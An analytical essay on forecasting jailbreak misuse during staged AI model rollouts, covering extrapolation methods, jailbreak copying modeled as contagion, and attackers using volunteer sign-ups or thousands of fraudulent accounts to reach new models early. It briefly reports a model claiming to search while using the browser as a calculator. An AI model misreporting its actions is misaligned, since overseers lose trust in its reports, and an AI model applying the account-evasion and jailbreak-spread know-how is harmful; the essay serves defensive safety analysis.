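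A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error across all sizes was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Estimates this rough may still distinguish a one-in-a-billion danger from a one-in-a-thousand one, which a quiet week can't do. The method also accounts for small risks that add up over many queries. If n queries have elicitation probabilities P₁ to Pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)…(1 − Pₙ). Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single query was likely to succeed.

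### Why a fixed set of queries matters

The forecasts assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, meaning that the mix of things people type doesn't change. The adversaries in the experiments also didn't adapt. A model wrote the queries by following one instruction repeatedly, and it never responded to a refusal by trying something different. A person looking for a jailbreak does, and so may soon type queries unlike any in the test.

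Copying breaks the assumption even if nobody invents anything new. Suppose a forecast for ten million queries correctly puts the elicitation probability of the most dangerous one at 10 percent. If the user who wrote it tries it once, it causes 0.1 incidents on average. If that user posts it and 20,000 people try it once each, it causes 2,000 on average. The elicitation probability is still correct, but the query causes far more incidents because it is now common instead of one in ten million.

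Jones and colleagues acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that they didn't study changes in the mix of queries. They suggest that data from a small beta test could partly correct for differences between test queries and real ones, but note that this doesn't account for changes over time. A canary cohort has the same limitation. They also propose updating their forecasts with new queries after release. That could reveal a jailbreak that is getting closer to working, if its author is trying it on the company's service and hasn't already succeeded.

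Several papers in 2026 tested or extended this approach. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be much too low if the test lacks a rare but dangerous kind of input. In its example, a game in which users try to get a model to reveal a password, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32 percent of the prompts. A test of 44 prompts therefore usually contained none, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test contained none, the line fitted to its scores reflected only the milder attacks.

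The same thing happened with prompts written by real people. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from the WildChat data and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. An offensive first word is very different from a successful jailbreak, but the direction of the error is worrying because an underestimate encourages a company to expand the rollout.

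They also tested the forecast when the mix of attacks changes. When they took the test prompts from only the mildest family of attacks in the password game and the later prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. To reduce the error, they fine-tuned the model so that its worst failures were easier to predict. This cut the squared error by a factor of about 60, and worked almost as well when the mix changed. But the training needed examples of the later attacks, which a company doesn't have if nobody has invented them yet. The largest models they trained also had only 8 billion parameters.

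In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 percent. A cohort in which most people give up after one refusal would therefore make these models look much safer than they are against someone who keeps trying.

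Collecting 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer to correct for this. With 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They used such estimates to predict the worst case among requests they hadn't tested, as Jones and colleagues had done with cruder measures of risk. But they also found that rewording a request without trying to attack the model could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. People who copy a jailbreak often change a few words, so a company that has measured the original may know little about how often the copies produce harmful answers.

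Measuring individual risks better can make the forecasts more precise. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes doing this by feeding its estimates into the method of Jones and colleagues. But the forecasts would still depend on which prompts people use. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They got substantially different probabilities for the same model when they drew prompts from different distributions, and they warn against reading their figures as estimates of how often the behaviour will occur in actual use.

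### Replaying real conversations

A company can test a new model under conditions closer to actual use by replaying its users' past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations with an older model, removes that model's last reply, has the new model write another, and uses an automated grader to look for misbehaviour. It can check hundreds of thousands of conversations this way before exposing any users to the new model.

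OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) found that its predictions were often good, with the typical prediction wrong by a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted disallowed content about violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies, which matched the rate after release. The worst error for that model was a factor of 21, for how often it used the web browser as a calculator while claiming to search. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. With a perfect simulation, changes in what users typed would have caused an error of at most a factor of about 2.5. This supports assuming a stable mix of queries, at least for ordinary use and common kinds of misbehaviour.

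At these rates, a large cohort is also unlikely to be completely quiet. If 100,000 users received one reply each, about 16 replies would contain disallowed content about violent wrongdoing, and the number could easily be 12 or 20 by chance. The first success of a new jailbreak would add one more, so the company would have to read the flagged conversations rather than count them to notice it.

Sample size limits how rare a behaviour the simulation can detect, just as it does for the cohort. Williams and colleagues wanted to be confident of finding any new kind of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release. They assumed that their audit would recognise a new kind if it appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled replies, they could rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only kinds that occurred in more than 0.00286 percent of replies. A behaviour just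 below that threshold would still occur about 286 times in ten million replies. The rule of three would put that limit at about 43, but it assumes that a single example is enough to reveal the problem.

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and recommends looking for rarer dangers by deliberately trying to break the model. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Collecting more conversations would make that failure more likely to appear, but wouldn't reveal a jailbreak that somebody invents afterwards.

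The conversations also leave out some of the people who matter most here. Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and everyone who uses the API. These exclusions have good privacy and technical reasons, but people planning to misuse a model have an obvious reason to choose a temporary chat, and anyone selling a product built on a jailbreak would probably use the API.

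## Can enlarging the rollout in steps measure how users affect one another?

A 1 percent cohort provides little information about copying, because 99 percent of the people who might copy a jailbreak don't have the new model yet. But the company can compare successive stages of the rollout. If misuse grows faster than the number of users with access, users are probably affecting one another, and the company may be able to use the pattern of growth to estimate misuse at full release.

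Most experiments rely on the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which holds that a person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment. This is reasonable for a headache pill, since your headache doesn't depend on whether your neighbour took one. Interference violates SUTVA. A vaccine causes interference, for example, because a vaccinated neighbour is less likely to infect you.

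In a rollout, the treatment is access to the new model, and the outcome is whether a user misuses it. Under SUTVA, a user with access is equally likely to misuse the model whether 1 percent or 100 percent of users have it, so total misuse is proportional to p. If users copy jailbreaks from one another, the same user is more likely to misuse it at 100 percent, because more people can find jailbreaks and pass them on. Comparing the canary with the control group measures only the effect of access on a user while almost nobody else has it, so it misses this increase. The company needs to know the total treatment effect, which is the average outcome if everyone had the new model minus the average outcome if nobody did.

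### Extending a curve to 100 percent

*Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) shows how to estimate the total treatment effect without a map of who influences whom. The company picks users at random, enlarges the group in steps, and measures the average outcome of the whole population at each step. It then fits a curve to these averages and extends the curve to p = 1. The paper's example of a suitable schedule is LinkedIn raising exposure from 1 to 2, 5, 10 and 20 percent over five days.

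Suppose an incident can happen only if two particular people, a discoverer and a copier, both have access. Each has access with probability p, so both do with probability p². If a third person has to adapt the jailbreak in between, the probability is p³. Adding up the probabilities of all possible incidents gives the curve, which is a polynomial in p. Its degree, β, is the largest number of people who must have access for one incident to occur. Google's "order two" faults, which grow with the square of traffic, are the case β = 2. It takes β + 1 points to determine a polynomial of degree β, and one of them can be p = 0, before the rollout begins.

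Suppose that at full release, 1,000 of a company's ten million users would find a jailbreak on their own in a week, and an average of 50 other users would copy each of them. If only a fraction p of users has access, that includes 1,000p of the discoverers and, on average, 50p of each one's copiers. The number of misusers is therefore 1,000p + 50,000p², or 0.1p + 5p² per 1,000 of the company's users.

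| Exposed fraction | Discoverers | Copiers | Misusers per 1,000 of all users | Forecast for full release if misuse were proportional to p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 0.0015 | 0.15 |
| 5% | 50 | 125 | 0.0175 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 100 | 500 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 50,000 | 5.1 | |

A company that multiplied its 1 percent result by 100 would expect 1,500 misusers at full release and get 51,000. If it instead measures misuse at 0, 1 and 5 percent, only one quadratic curve, F(p), passes through all three points, and its value at full release is

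F(1) = 1,881 × F(0) − 2,375 × F(0.01) + 495 × F(0.05).

Since F(0) is zero, this gives −3.5625 + 8.6625, which is exactly 5.1.

### How errors grow

The multipliers are so large because the company is extending a curve from 5 percent to 100 percent. If it overlooks one of the 15 misusers at the 1 percent stage, its forecast rises by 2,375 people. Even with perfect monitoring, the counts would vary by chance. If they varied like independent random events, the forecast would usually fall between about 29,000 and 73,000. Even the bottom of that wide range is about 19 times the simple forecast of 1,500. The company could therefore learn something important from two stages, provided that the curve is quadratic and the monitors work equally well at both. If the monitors caught every misuser at 1 percent but only 40 percent of them at 5 percent, the forecast would be negative.

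Measuring at later stages reduces the problem. With readings at 0, 25 and 50 percent, the multipliers on the last two are only −8 and 6, but half the users already have the model by the final reading.

More complicated curves are much harder to extend. Cortez and colleagues derive an upper limit on the forecast's variance that grows in proportion to (β/p)^(2β), where p is the largest exposed fraction so far. At 5 percent, going from β = 2 to β = 3 makes this factor about 18,000 times larger. They assume that the experimenter knows β, and they recommend choosing a low value when it is unknown, which makes the forecast steadier but can bias it. For example, suppose some incidents need three people, which adds 20p³ misusers per 1,000 users. This term adds 25 misusers at the 5 percent stage and 200,000 at full release. A quadratic forecast from the 1 and 5 percent stages would be about 63,000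 misusers at full release, when the true number is 251,000.

The method also needs some misuse to measure, because zero readings at every stage produce a forecast of zero. The rule of three doesn't solve this, because its limit of 3/p assumes that misuse is proportional to p. If every incident needed two people with access, the limit would be roughly 3/p², so seeing no incidents at the 1 percent stage would be consistent with as many as 30,000 at full release, rather than 300. Even 30,000 is too low if many people can copy one discoverer, since clustered incidents are easier to miss altogether.

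### What the curve leaves out

Cortez and colleagues assume that a user's outcome depends only on the treatment of that user's neighbours, meaning the people who can directly affect that outcome. They consider the assumption only mildly restrictive, because the experimenter doesn't need to know who the neighbours are. But their guarantee that the error shrinks as the population grows applies to sparse networks, in which the largest number of neighbours any user has grows more slowly than the logarithm of the population. The natural logarithm of ten million is about 16, while one post on a jailbreak forum can reach thousands of people.

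They also assume that β is low, which they say generally rules out threshold and saturation effects. A threshold effect would occur if people tried a jailbreak only after seeing several friends succeed with it. Saturation would occur if a user who already had one working jailbreak had no use for a second. Threshold effects are more dangerous for the company because misuse can stay near zero for several stages and then jump. *Slightly generalized Generalized Contagion* (2017) shows that such a jump can occur when two exposures together have more than twice the effect of one. In that case, even a small group of initial users can set off sudden, large growth just past the critical point.

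Finally, the network has to be static. That is doubtful for jailbreaks, since people may join a forum to get one that was posted there.

Some assumptions of this kind are unavoidable. *Experimenting with Networks* (2025) concludes that an experimenter needs either many neighbourhoods that have little effect on one another or confidence about the form that interference takes. At the start of a rollout, a company doesn't know whether its jailbreakers fall into such neighbourhoods or what form the interference takes, but it may be able to learn something about the form.

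Boyarsky, Namkoong and Pouget-Abadie (2023), in *Modeling Interference Using Experiment Roll-out*, use the stages to choose between models of how people affect one another. They set aside the data from one stage, fit each model to the other stages, and check how well it predicts the data they set aside. After doing this for every stage, they choose the model with the smallest average error. In simulations with 1,000 people and a rollout to 50 percent in five equal steps, this method chose the wrong model 12.6 percent of the time. When half the people had the treatment at every stage, so that exposure never varied, it chose the wrong model 81.2 percent of the time.

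Boyarsky and colleagues recommend that the candidate models include one with no interference. An AI company could use it to test whether copying matters at all. If the model without copying predicts the missing stages best, either there is little copying or the company's other models don't describe it properly. But they point out that if interference appeared only above 51 percent exposure, every procedure they tried would fail, because none of the data would contain it. This would happen if a group of jailbreakers agreed to wait for full release.

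### Measuring copying inside communities

Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2025), in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, propose concentrating access in selected communities to shorten the extrapolation. A company that wants only 5 percent of its users to have the model could select communities containing 10 percent of its users, then raise access in steps to half of the people in those communities. This would let the company measure effects at up to 50 percent exposure within those communities.

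If the communities were completely separate and behaved like the earlier example, the company could measure misuse at 25 and 50 percent. Overlooking one misuser at the 25 percent stage would then change the forecast for all ten million users by 80 people instead of 2,375. In a simulation based on a network of products that Amazon customers bought together, with 10 percent treated and β = 3, an ordinary rollout had a mean squared error of 38. Concentrating treatment on a randomly selected part of the network cut the error to 0.32. Selecting groups of similar products instead cut it to about 0.2, and selecting groups using the full network cut it to about 0.02.

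The design works less well when people are influenced from outside their own group. Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues show that if every effect between people increases the outcome, as copying would, the estimate tends to be too low because it leaves out effects that cross between groups. A jailbreak forum with members from thousands of workplaces would create many such effects.

The design improves the company's forecast by allowing more copying, so it also causes some of the harm it measures. In the earlier example, 5 percent of users were chosen at random and 175 people misused the model. If the same number of users were concentrated in communities, 1,300 would misuse it, because more of the people who might copy each discoverer would have access.

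### When copies lead to more copies

In the example so far, copiers got the jailbreak from its discoverer and didn't pass it on. If copiers share it too, the important quantity is the reproduction number, R, the average number of new users that each current user of a jailbreak leads to. Epidemiologists use the same number for infections. *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* (Mummah, Hoff and colleagues, 2020) lists R for human-to-human transmission as about 0.3 for monkeypox in the 1980s and 1.5 to 2.5 for Ebola.

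Suppose each user of a jailbreak would spread it to 20 new users if everyone had access to the model. If only a fraction p have access, and people share without regard to who has it, then R = 20p. The 20 is invented, and the calculation also assumes that every user is equally likely to pass the jailbreak on.

At the 1 percent stage, R is 0.2. A discoverer brings about 0.2 copiers on average, they bring about 0.04 more, and so on. As Mummah and colleagues explain for outbreaks of disease, the average total when R is below 1 is

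1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

A discovery therefore reaches 1.25 users on average, including the discoverer. At 4 percent, R is 0.8 and the average is five. At 4.5 percent it is ten, and at 4.9 percent it is 50. At 5 percent, R reaches 1 and the sum no longer has a finite value. Above that threshold, copying can keep growing until it runs out of people willing to use the jailbreak. At 10 percent, R is 2, so the number of new users doubles on average with each round of copying.

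A quiet 1 percent stage therefore doesn't rule out rapid spread at 10 percent. The company might even detect a new jailbreak at 1 percent and be reassured that hardly anyone had copied it.

A 10 percent stage in which no jailbreak spreads widely could be misleading too. Even above the threshold, a chain of copying can die out by chance. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* gives the probability as 1/Rⁿ for n separate starting cases. With R = 2, that is 50 percent for one discoverer and 12.5 percent for three. The figures depend on how unevenly people share, but one jailbreak dying out doesn't show that the next one will.

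Chains of copying also defeat the polynomial method. If 1,000 people would discover a jailbreak at full release, the expected number of misusers below the threshold is 1,000p/(1 − 20p), which equals

1,000 × (p + 20p² + 400p³ + …).

Every power of p appears, so no polynomial of fixed degree is correct. A quadratic curve through the values at 0, 1 and 4 percent predicts 125,000 misusers at full release. But in the model, R would be 20 at that point, and the jailbreak could reach almost everyone willing to use it.

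In the same model, percentage rollouts have a real advantage, because keeping p low reduces copying by a larger factor than it reduces the number of users. In the earlier quadratic example, giving access to one hundredth of users resulted in about one 3,400th as much misuse as a full release. In the branching model, the company can prevent sustained copying by staying under 5 percent. But it can't stay there if it wants to release the AI model to everyone, and the more a small cohort suppresses copying, the less the company can learn about copying from it.

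### How large is R for a jailbreak?

Measured values for other things people share online are far lower than 20. Kucharski (2016), in *Modelling the transmission dynamics of online social contagion*, estimated R at 1.9 to 2.5 for four online crazes in Britain in which participants nominated friends, including the ice bucket challenge. Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues (2020), in *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter*, found that each retweet led to an average of 0.46 further retweets for posts about Ireland's same-sex marriage referendum and 0.90 for posts containing links.

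If a jailbreak had an R of 2 at full release, the threshold would be at 50 percent exposure instead of 5 percent. If it had an R of 0.9, copying would never become self-sustaining, although each discovery would still reach ten users on average. These comparisons are imperfect because Kucharski studied crazes that had already succeeded and used Google searches as a proxy for participation, while retweeting takes one click and requires no interest in bypassing a safeguard. An R below 1 among copiers also doesn't guarantee a small outbreak, because a discoverer who posts on a busy forum may have thousands of direct copiers even if none of them shares the jailbreak further.

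The company could try to estimate R from its own users. Mummah and colleagues show that when R is below 1, it equals the expected share of cases that people caught from other people. Suppose the company found 15 misusers at the 1 percent stage and could tell that three of them had copied their jailbreak from others in the cohort. That share is 20 percent, so R would be about 0.2 at that stage. If R rises in proportion to exposure, it would reach the threshold of 1 at 5 percent exposure and 20 at full release.

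But three copiers are too few for a precise estimate. If the 15 cases are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of copiers runs from about 4 to 48 percent, which puts the threshold between about 2 and 23 percent exposure. The company would also have to distinguish copiers from discoverers, and its records may not allow that.

Researchers have started to apply the same idea to AI agents that spread harmful behaviour to one another. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the reproduction number as a quantity to estimate for each deployment, because limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can all change the threshold. Testing how easily one agent affects another doesn't directly reveal the reproduction number. The same is probably true of jailbreaks, since testing whether a prompt works doesn't show how many people will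 pass it on.

Each stage also has to last long enough for copying to finish, because Boyarsky and colleagues' method needs outcomes measured after interference has had its full effect. In the branching model, one round of copying accounts for 96 percent of the eventual total at the 1 percent stage, but reaching 95 percent takes 13 rounds at the 4 percent stage. The crazes that Kucharski studied took one to two days per round, so at two days a round the 4 percent stage would need almost four weeks. After two days, a discovery would have reached 1.8 users on average instead of the eventual five. A company that enlarged the rollout every day would therefore underestimate copying most at the stages closest to the threshold.

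### Communities of people with access

The formula R = 20p assumes that someone with access is no more likely than anyone else to know other people with access. But an employer may get the new model for all its staff, or early users may join the same online group to discuss it.

Vaccination poses a similar problem. In a simple model, an infection can't spread widely if more than 1 − 1/R₀ of people are immune, where R₀ is the reproduction number when nobody is immune. For an R₀ of 20, that is 95 percent. If people without access to a model are treated as immune to its jailbreaks, this gives the same 5 percent threshold as before. But *Estimating the risk and spatial spread of measles* notes that measles outbreaks still occur in countries where more than 95 percent of people have had at least one vaccine dose, because unvaccinated people tend to cluster.

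Hiraoka, Rizi and colleagues (2021), in *Herd Immunity and Epidemic Size in Networks with Vaccination Homophily*, measure clustering with an index, h. It is 0 when people mix without regard to vaccination and 1 when vaccinated and unvaccinated people have no contact with each other. Applied to model access, their formula means that a fraction p + (1 − p)h of the contacts of a person with access also have it. In the branching model, therefore,

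R = 20 × (p + (1 − p)h).

If h is 0.02, the threshold falls from 5 percent exposure to about 3 percent. If h is 0.05, about 6 percent of a person's contacts in a 1 percent cohort have access, instead of 1 percent, and R is 1.19. Hiraoka and colleagues show that the threshold disappears once h reaches 1/R₀, which is 0.05 here. Copying can then sustain itself in a cohort of any size, although still only among people with access.

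Drawing individual users at random keeps h close to zero at first, which is a good reason to prefer it to admitting whole organisations, but members of the cohort can still find one another afterwards. A single index such as h also may not describe the clustering well enough. In one example in *Homophily Within and Across Groups* (2024), the critical threshold ranged from 0.5 to 0.64 at the same h, depending on how smaller groups were arranged within larger ones.

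### People who save jailbreaks for later

The comparison with immunity is limited because a person without access to the new model can still read a jailbreak, save it, and pass it on, whereas a vaccinated person usually doesn't carry the disease.

Suppose people without access pass on a jailbreak only 5 percent as readily as people with access. With no clustering, Hiraoka and colleagues' formula for imperfect vaccines gives R = 20 × (p + 0.05 × (1 − p)), which is at least 1 for every value of p. The jailbreak could then circulate widely during a 1 percent stage, mostly among people who couldn't use it yet.

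Suppose a jailbreak reaches 20,000 people who want to use it. At the 1 percent stage, about 200 of them have access, and the rest save it for later. When the company expands to 10 percent, about 1,800 more can use it on the first day, without any further copying. If the company noticed the first 200, multiplying that number by 100 would give the right forecast for this group, because the jailbreak had already been discovered. The company is much more likely to be surprised if the jailbreak first appears in a private group with few or no members in the cohort, perhaps because someone adapted it on an older model.

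Economists have the same problem when a policy reaches different places at different times. *Difference-in-Differences Under Network Interference* (2025) warns that people treated earlier may affect the outcomes of those treated later, which can make comparisons between them unreliable. *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers* (2026) separates the effect of other people's adoption on someone who hasn't yet adopted from the effect of that person's own later adoption. If someone saves a jailbreak while waiting for the new model, the first effect on their misuse of that model would be zero, because they can't use it yet. The second effect would be large, but partly because of what they learned while waiting. To separate the two, the company would need to know who had seen the jailbreak before getting access, but people often see jailbreaks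 outside its service.

### Attackers and companies that change between stages

All these forecasts become less reliable if the jailbreak changes during the rollout. Suppose the company is at 4 percent, where R is 0.8, and somebody rewrites a difficult jailbreak so that anyone can use it. If each user's sharing would now produce 40 new users of the jailbreak at full release instead of 20, R rises to 1.6, above the threshold of 1, even if the company admits no one else.

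Improving the safeguards between stages can also make the company's forecast wrong. In the quadratic example, suppose the company measures 15 misusers at 1 percent, then improves its safeguards and halves all misuse before the 5 percent stage. It finds about 88 misusers there instead of 175, and the curve fitted to these measurements gives a forecast of about 7,700 at full release. The true number with the improved safeguards would be 25,500. The forecast is too low because the effect of the improvement looks like weak copying. To avoid this, the company would have to repeat the 1 percent stage with the new safeguards or keep the safeguards fixed while it measured. Keeping them fixed would be hard to justify if it knew about a dangerous jailbreak.

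Cortez and colleagues suggest correcting for changes over time by observing people who haven't yet received the treatment. Like the canary's control group, this would correct for a news story that affected everyone, but not for a jailbreak that worked only on the new model. *On Evolution-Based Models for Experimentation Under Interference* (2025) instead tracks how outcomes develop as the treatment spreads. Random assignment activates a representative sample of the hidden links between people, so the researcher doesn't have to reconstruct the network. That could help a company study copying that is already under way, but it can't sample the effects of a jailbreak that nobody has written yet.

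### Have AI companies tried this?

No AI company is known to have published an estimate of how jailbreak copying changes as it widens access to a model. The 2023 paper on choosing between models of interference had a co-author at Google Research, but its examples concern advertising auctions. OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations is probably the closest published work by an AI company, but it cannot represent one user passing a prompt to another.

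AI companies may have done such analyses privately. They have information that outside researchers lack, including when each account got access and which accounts sent nearly identical prompts. A company could report how many misusers it detected at each stage, what share seemed to be copying others, and any changes it made to its safeguards between stages. It could do this without publishing the jailbreaks.

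## Do attackers reach a new model before ordinary users?

The calculations so far assumed that every user was equally likely to be in the canary cohort. That is true only if the company picks the cohort at random and each person has one account. If the company instead admits people who ask or pay for early access, people who earn a living or a reputation from jailbreaks have more reason than most to seek it.

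### When the first users are volunteers

Suppose 1,000 of a company's ten million users want to break its new model. A random 1 percent cohort would include about ten of these attackers. If the company instead invites people to sign up, and 1 percent of ordinary users do so but half of the attackers do, the cohort still has about 100,000 people, but about 500 of them are attackers. The small cohort protects ordinary users as well as before, but it hardly limits attackers, because half of them already have access.

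The company does learn about weaknesses much sooner. In the earlier example, 50 people each had a 20 percent chance of finding a jailbreak in a week, and there was a 90 percent chance that a random cohort would produce none. If each of the 50 has an even chance of signing up, the chance of a week with no jailbreak falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. A company that began with even odds that the model was breakable could then lower its estimate to about 0.5 percent after such a week, compared with 47 percent for a random cohort. This assumes that the attackers start at once and that the company notices when they succeed.

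The same cohort is a poor guide to how much misuse to expect at full release. If a fifth of its 500 attackers succeed, the company finds 100 misusers. Because the cohort is 1% of users, the company multiplies by 100 and predicts 10,000. If the other 500 attackers are equally skilled, the true number is 200 before anyone copies a jailbreak.

Comparing stages also becomes misleading. Suppose the company now expands to 10 percent by lottery. The new users include only about 45 attackers, nine of whom succeed, so the total rises to 109 misusers among a million people. Misuse per user has fallen by almost nine tenths, although the model is no safer. If copying had added another 400 misusers, the rate would still have fallen by about half, and the company might have concluded that users weren't influencing one another.

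### What happened when Fable 5 launched

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic added classifiers that passed risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Within 48 hours of the release, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker well known for jailbreaks, claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. As evidence, he posted screenshots that appeared to show useful answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said were the model's internal instructions.

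Anthropic said in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* that the reported jailbreak wasn't real, because Fable 5 hadn't produced some of the answers and the rest contained general, publicly available information. A wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous material. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), however, states without qualification that somebody bypassed the restriction within days.

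Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic reserved the word for methods that get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said that coaxing a model to continue after a refusal is a familiar weakness of nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers working. In the broader sense of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, Pliny may well have had a jailbreak, but his screenshots don't show that it was dangerous. Only Anthropic could check the screenshots against its records, and it had an obvious interest in the answer.

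There is better evidence for a method that researchers at Amazon found in the same few days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. The bypass was therefore genuine but gave an attacker nothing that older models didn't already offer. (It still led to the model's suspension three days after launch.)

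Some jailbreaks that work on a new model are known before its release. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty, tested Fable 5 with jailbreaks it already knew. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 of them worked on the first day, compared with 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7. The counts may overstate the improvement, because the suspension cut the tests short and Hall treats 11 as a minimum. They also don't show how dangerous the resulting answers were.

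None of this amounts to confirmed harm. On 30 June, Anthropic judged all the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 to be minor and knew of no universal one. Its later survey of serious misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers espionage, extortion, fraud and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people behind them used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Fable and Mythos models, Anthropic's most capable, appeared in only one case, which involved copying the model's abilities rather than using it to attack anyone.

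This is some evidence against the idea that the most dangerous users rush to the newest model. People who wanted to show that they could break Fable 5 turned up within hours, while people who were stealing data seem to have kept using the models they already had. An attacker whose methods work on an older model has little reason to switch to one with stronger safeguards. But Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those nine months, and the survey includes only operations that Anthropic detected.

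Fable 5 was also a general release, so these events show how quickly people took an interest in it, not how a canary release would have performed. If Anthropic had given the model to a random 1 percent of accounts, and Pliny had only one account, he would have had a 99 percent chance of being left out of the first stage.

### One person, many accounts

Most online services can't easily select people at random, so they select accounts. If a 1 percent rollout selects each account independently, someone with 300 accounts has a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of getting at least one in. The rule of three applies again here, so if each account has probability p of being selected, a person needs roughly 3/p accounts for a 95 percent chance of access.

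| Exposed fraction | Accounts needed for a 95% chance of a place | Average number of places for a holder of 20,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 20 |
| 1% | 299 | 200 |
| 10% | 29 | 2,000 |

Three hundred accounts might not be expensive. Trim's tutorial quoted $4 for a black-market key to Claude. At that price, 300 keys would cost $1,200, if each belonged to a different account.

Some organisations have far more than 300 accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which is training one model on the answers of another. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went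 through resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

*Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu) describes a letter to two US senators in which Anthropic attributed to Alibaba 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) gives a later count of 151 million exchanges between May and July. The periods overlap, so the totals can't simply be added.

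These figures all come only from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for restrictions on selling them chips. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba didn't immediately respond in September. But the size of the networks matters more for a rollout than who was behind them, and Anthropic can count suspicious accounts more reliably than it can identify their owners.

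When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Few ordinary customers probably switched that quickly.

A 1 percent lottery would have made that harder. Distillation needs a great many answers, and only about 200 accounts in a network of 20,000 would have had the new model. To move half its traffic to that model, the network would have had to send 50 times the usual load through each of those accounts, and a company would have had a good chance of noticing. It might still have been possible, since the loads in the Alibaba figures vary almost as widely. Accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day in the spring, but about 850 on the busiest day of the later period, when Anthropic counted some 3,500 accounts.

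A jailbreaker may need only one place in the rollout, so random selection does more to slow bulk copying of a model than to keep out a determined person looking for a weakness.

### Drawing people instead of accounts

A company can reduce this advantage by counting linked accounts as a single entry in the lottery. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, behaved identically and sent requests at coordinated times, and a company can look for such links before it draws a cohort. If it linked all 300 of one person's accounts, that person's chance of a place would fall from 95 percent to 1 percent. If it missed 30 of them, the person would have 31 entries and a chance of 1 − 0.99^31, or about 27 percent. Moonshot's accounts were harder to link because they were of several types.

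Excluding accounts opened after the rollout begins would also help, because otherwise each replacement for a banned account gives an attacker another chance of getting the new model. This wouldn't stop a network that had built up its accounts earlier, as MiniMax's resellers apparently had.

Linking accounts can also mistakenly group unrelated users. Students at one university, for example, may share an internet address and a payment arrangement without knowing one another. If the company treats them as a single entry, it admits or excludes them as a group, which lowers the effective sample size.

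One account can also carry requests from many people. The reseller with 20,000 accounts mixed its distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. Anthropic also alleges, according to Internazionale, that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' live conversations to Claude and trained on the replies. If so, those customers were using Claude without an account and presumably without knowing it.

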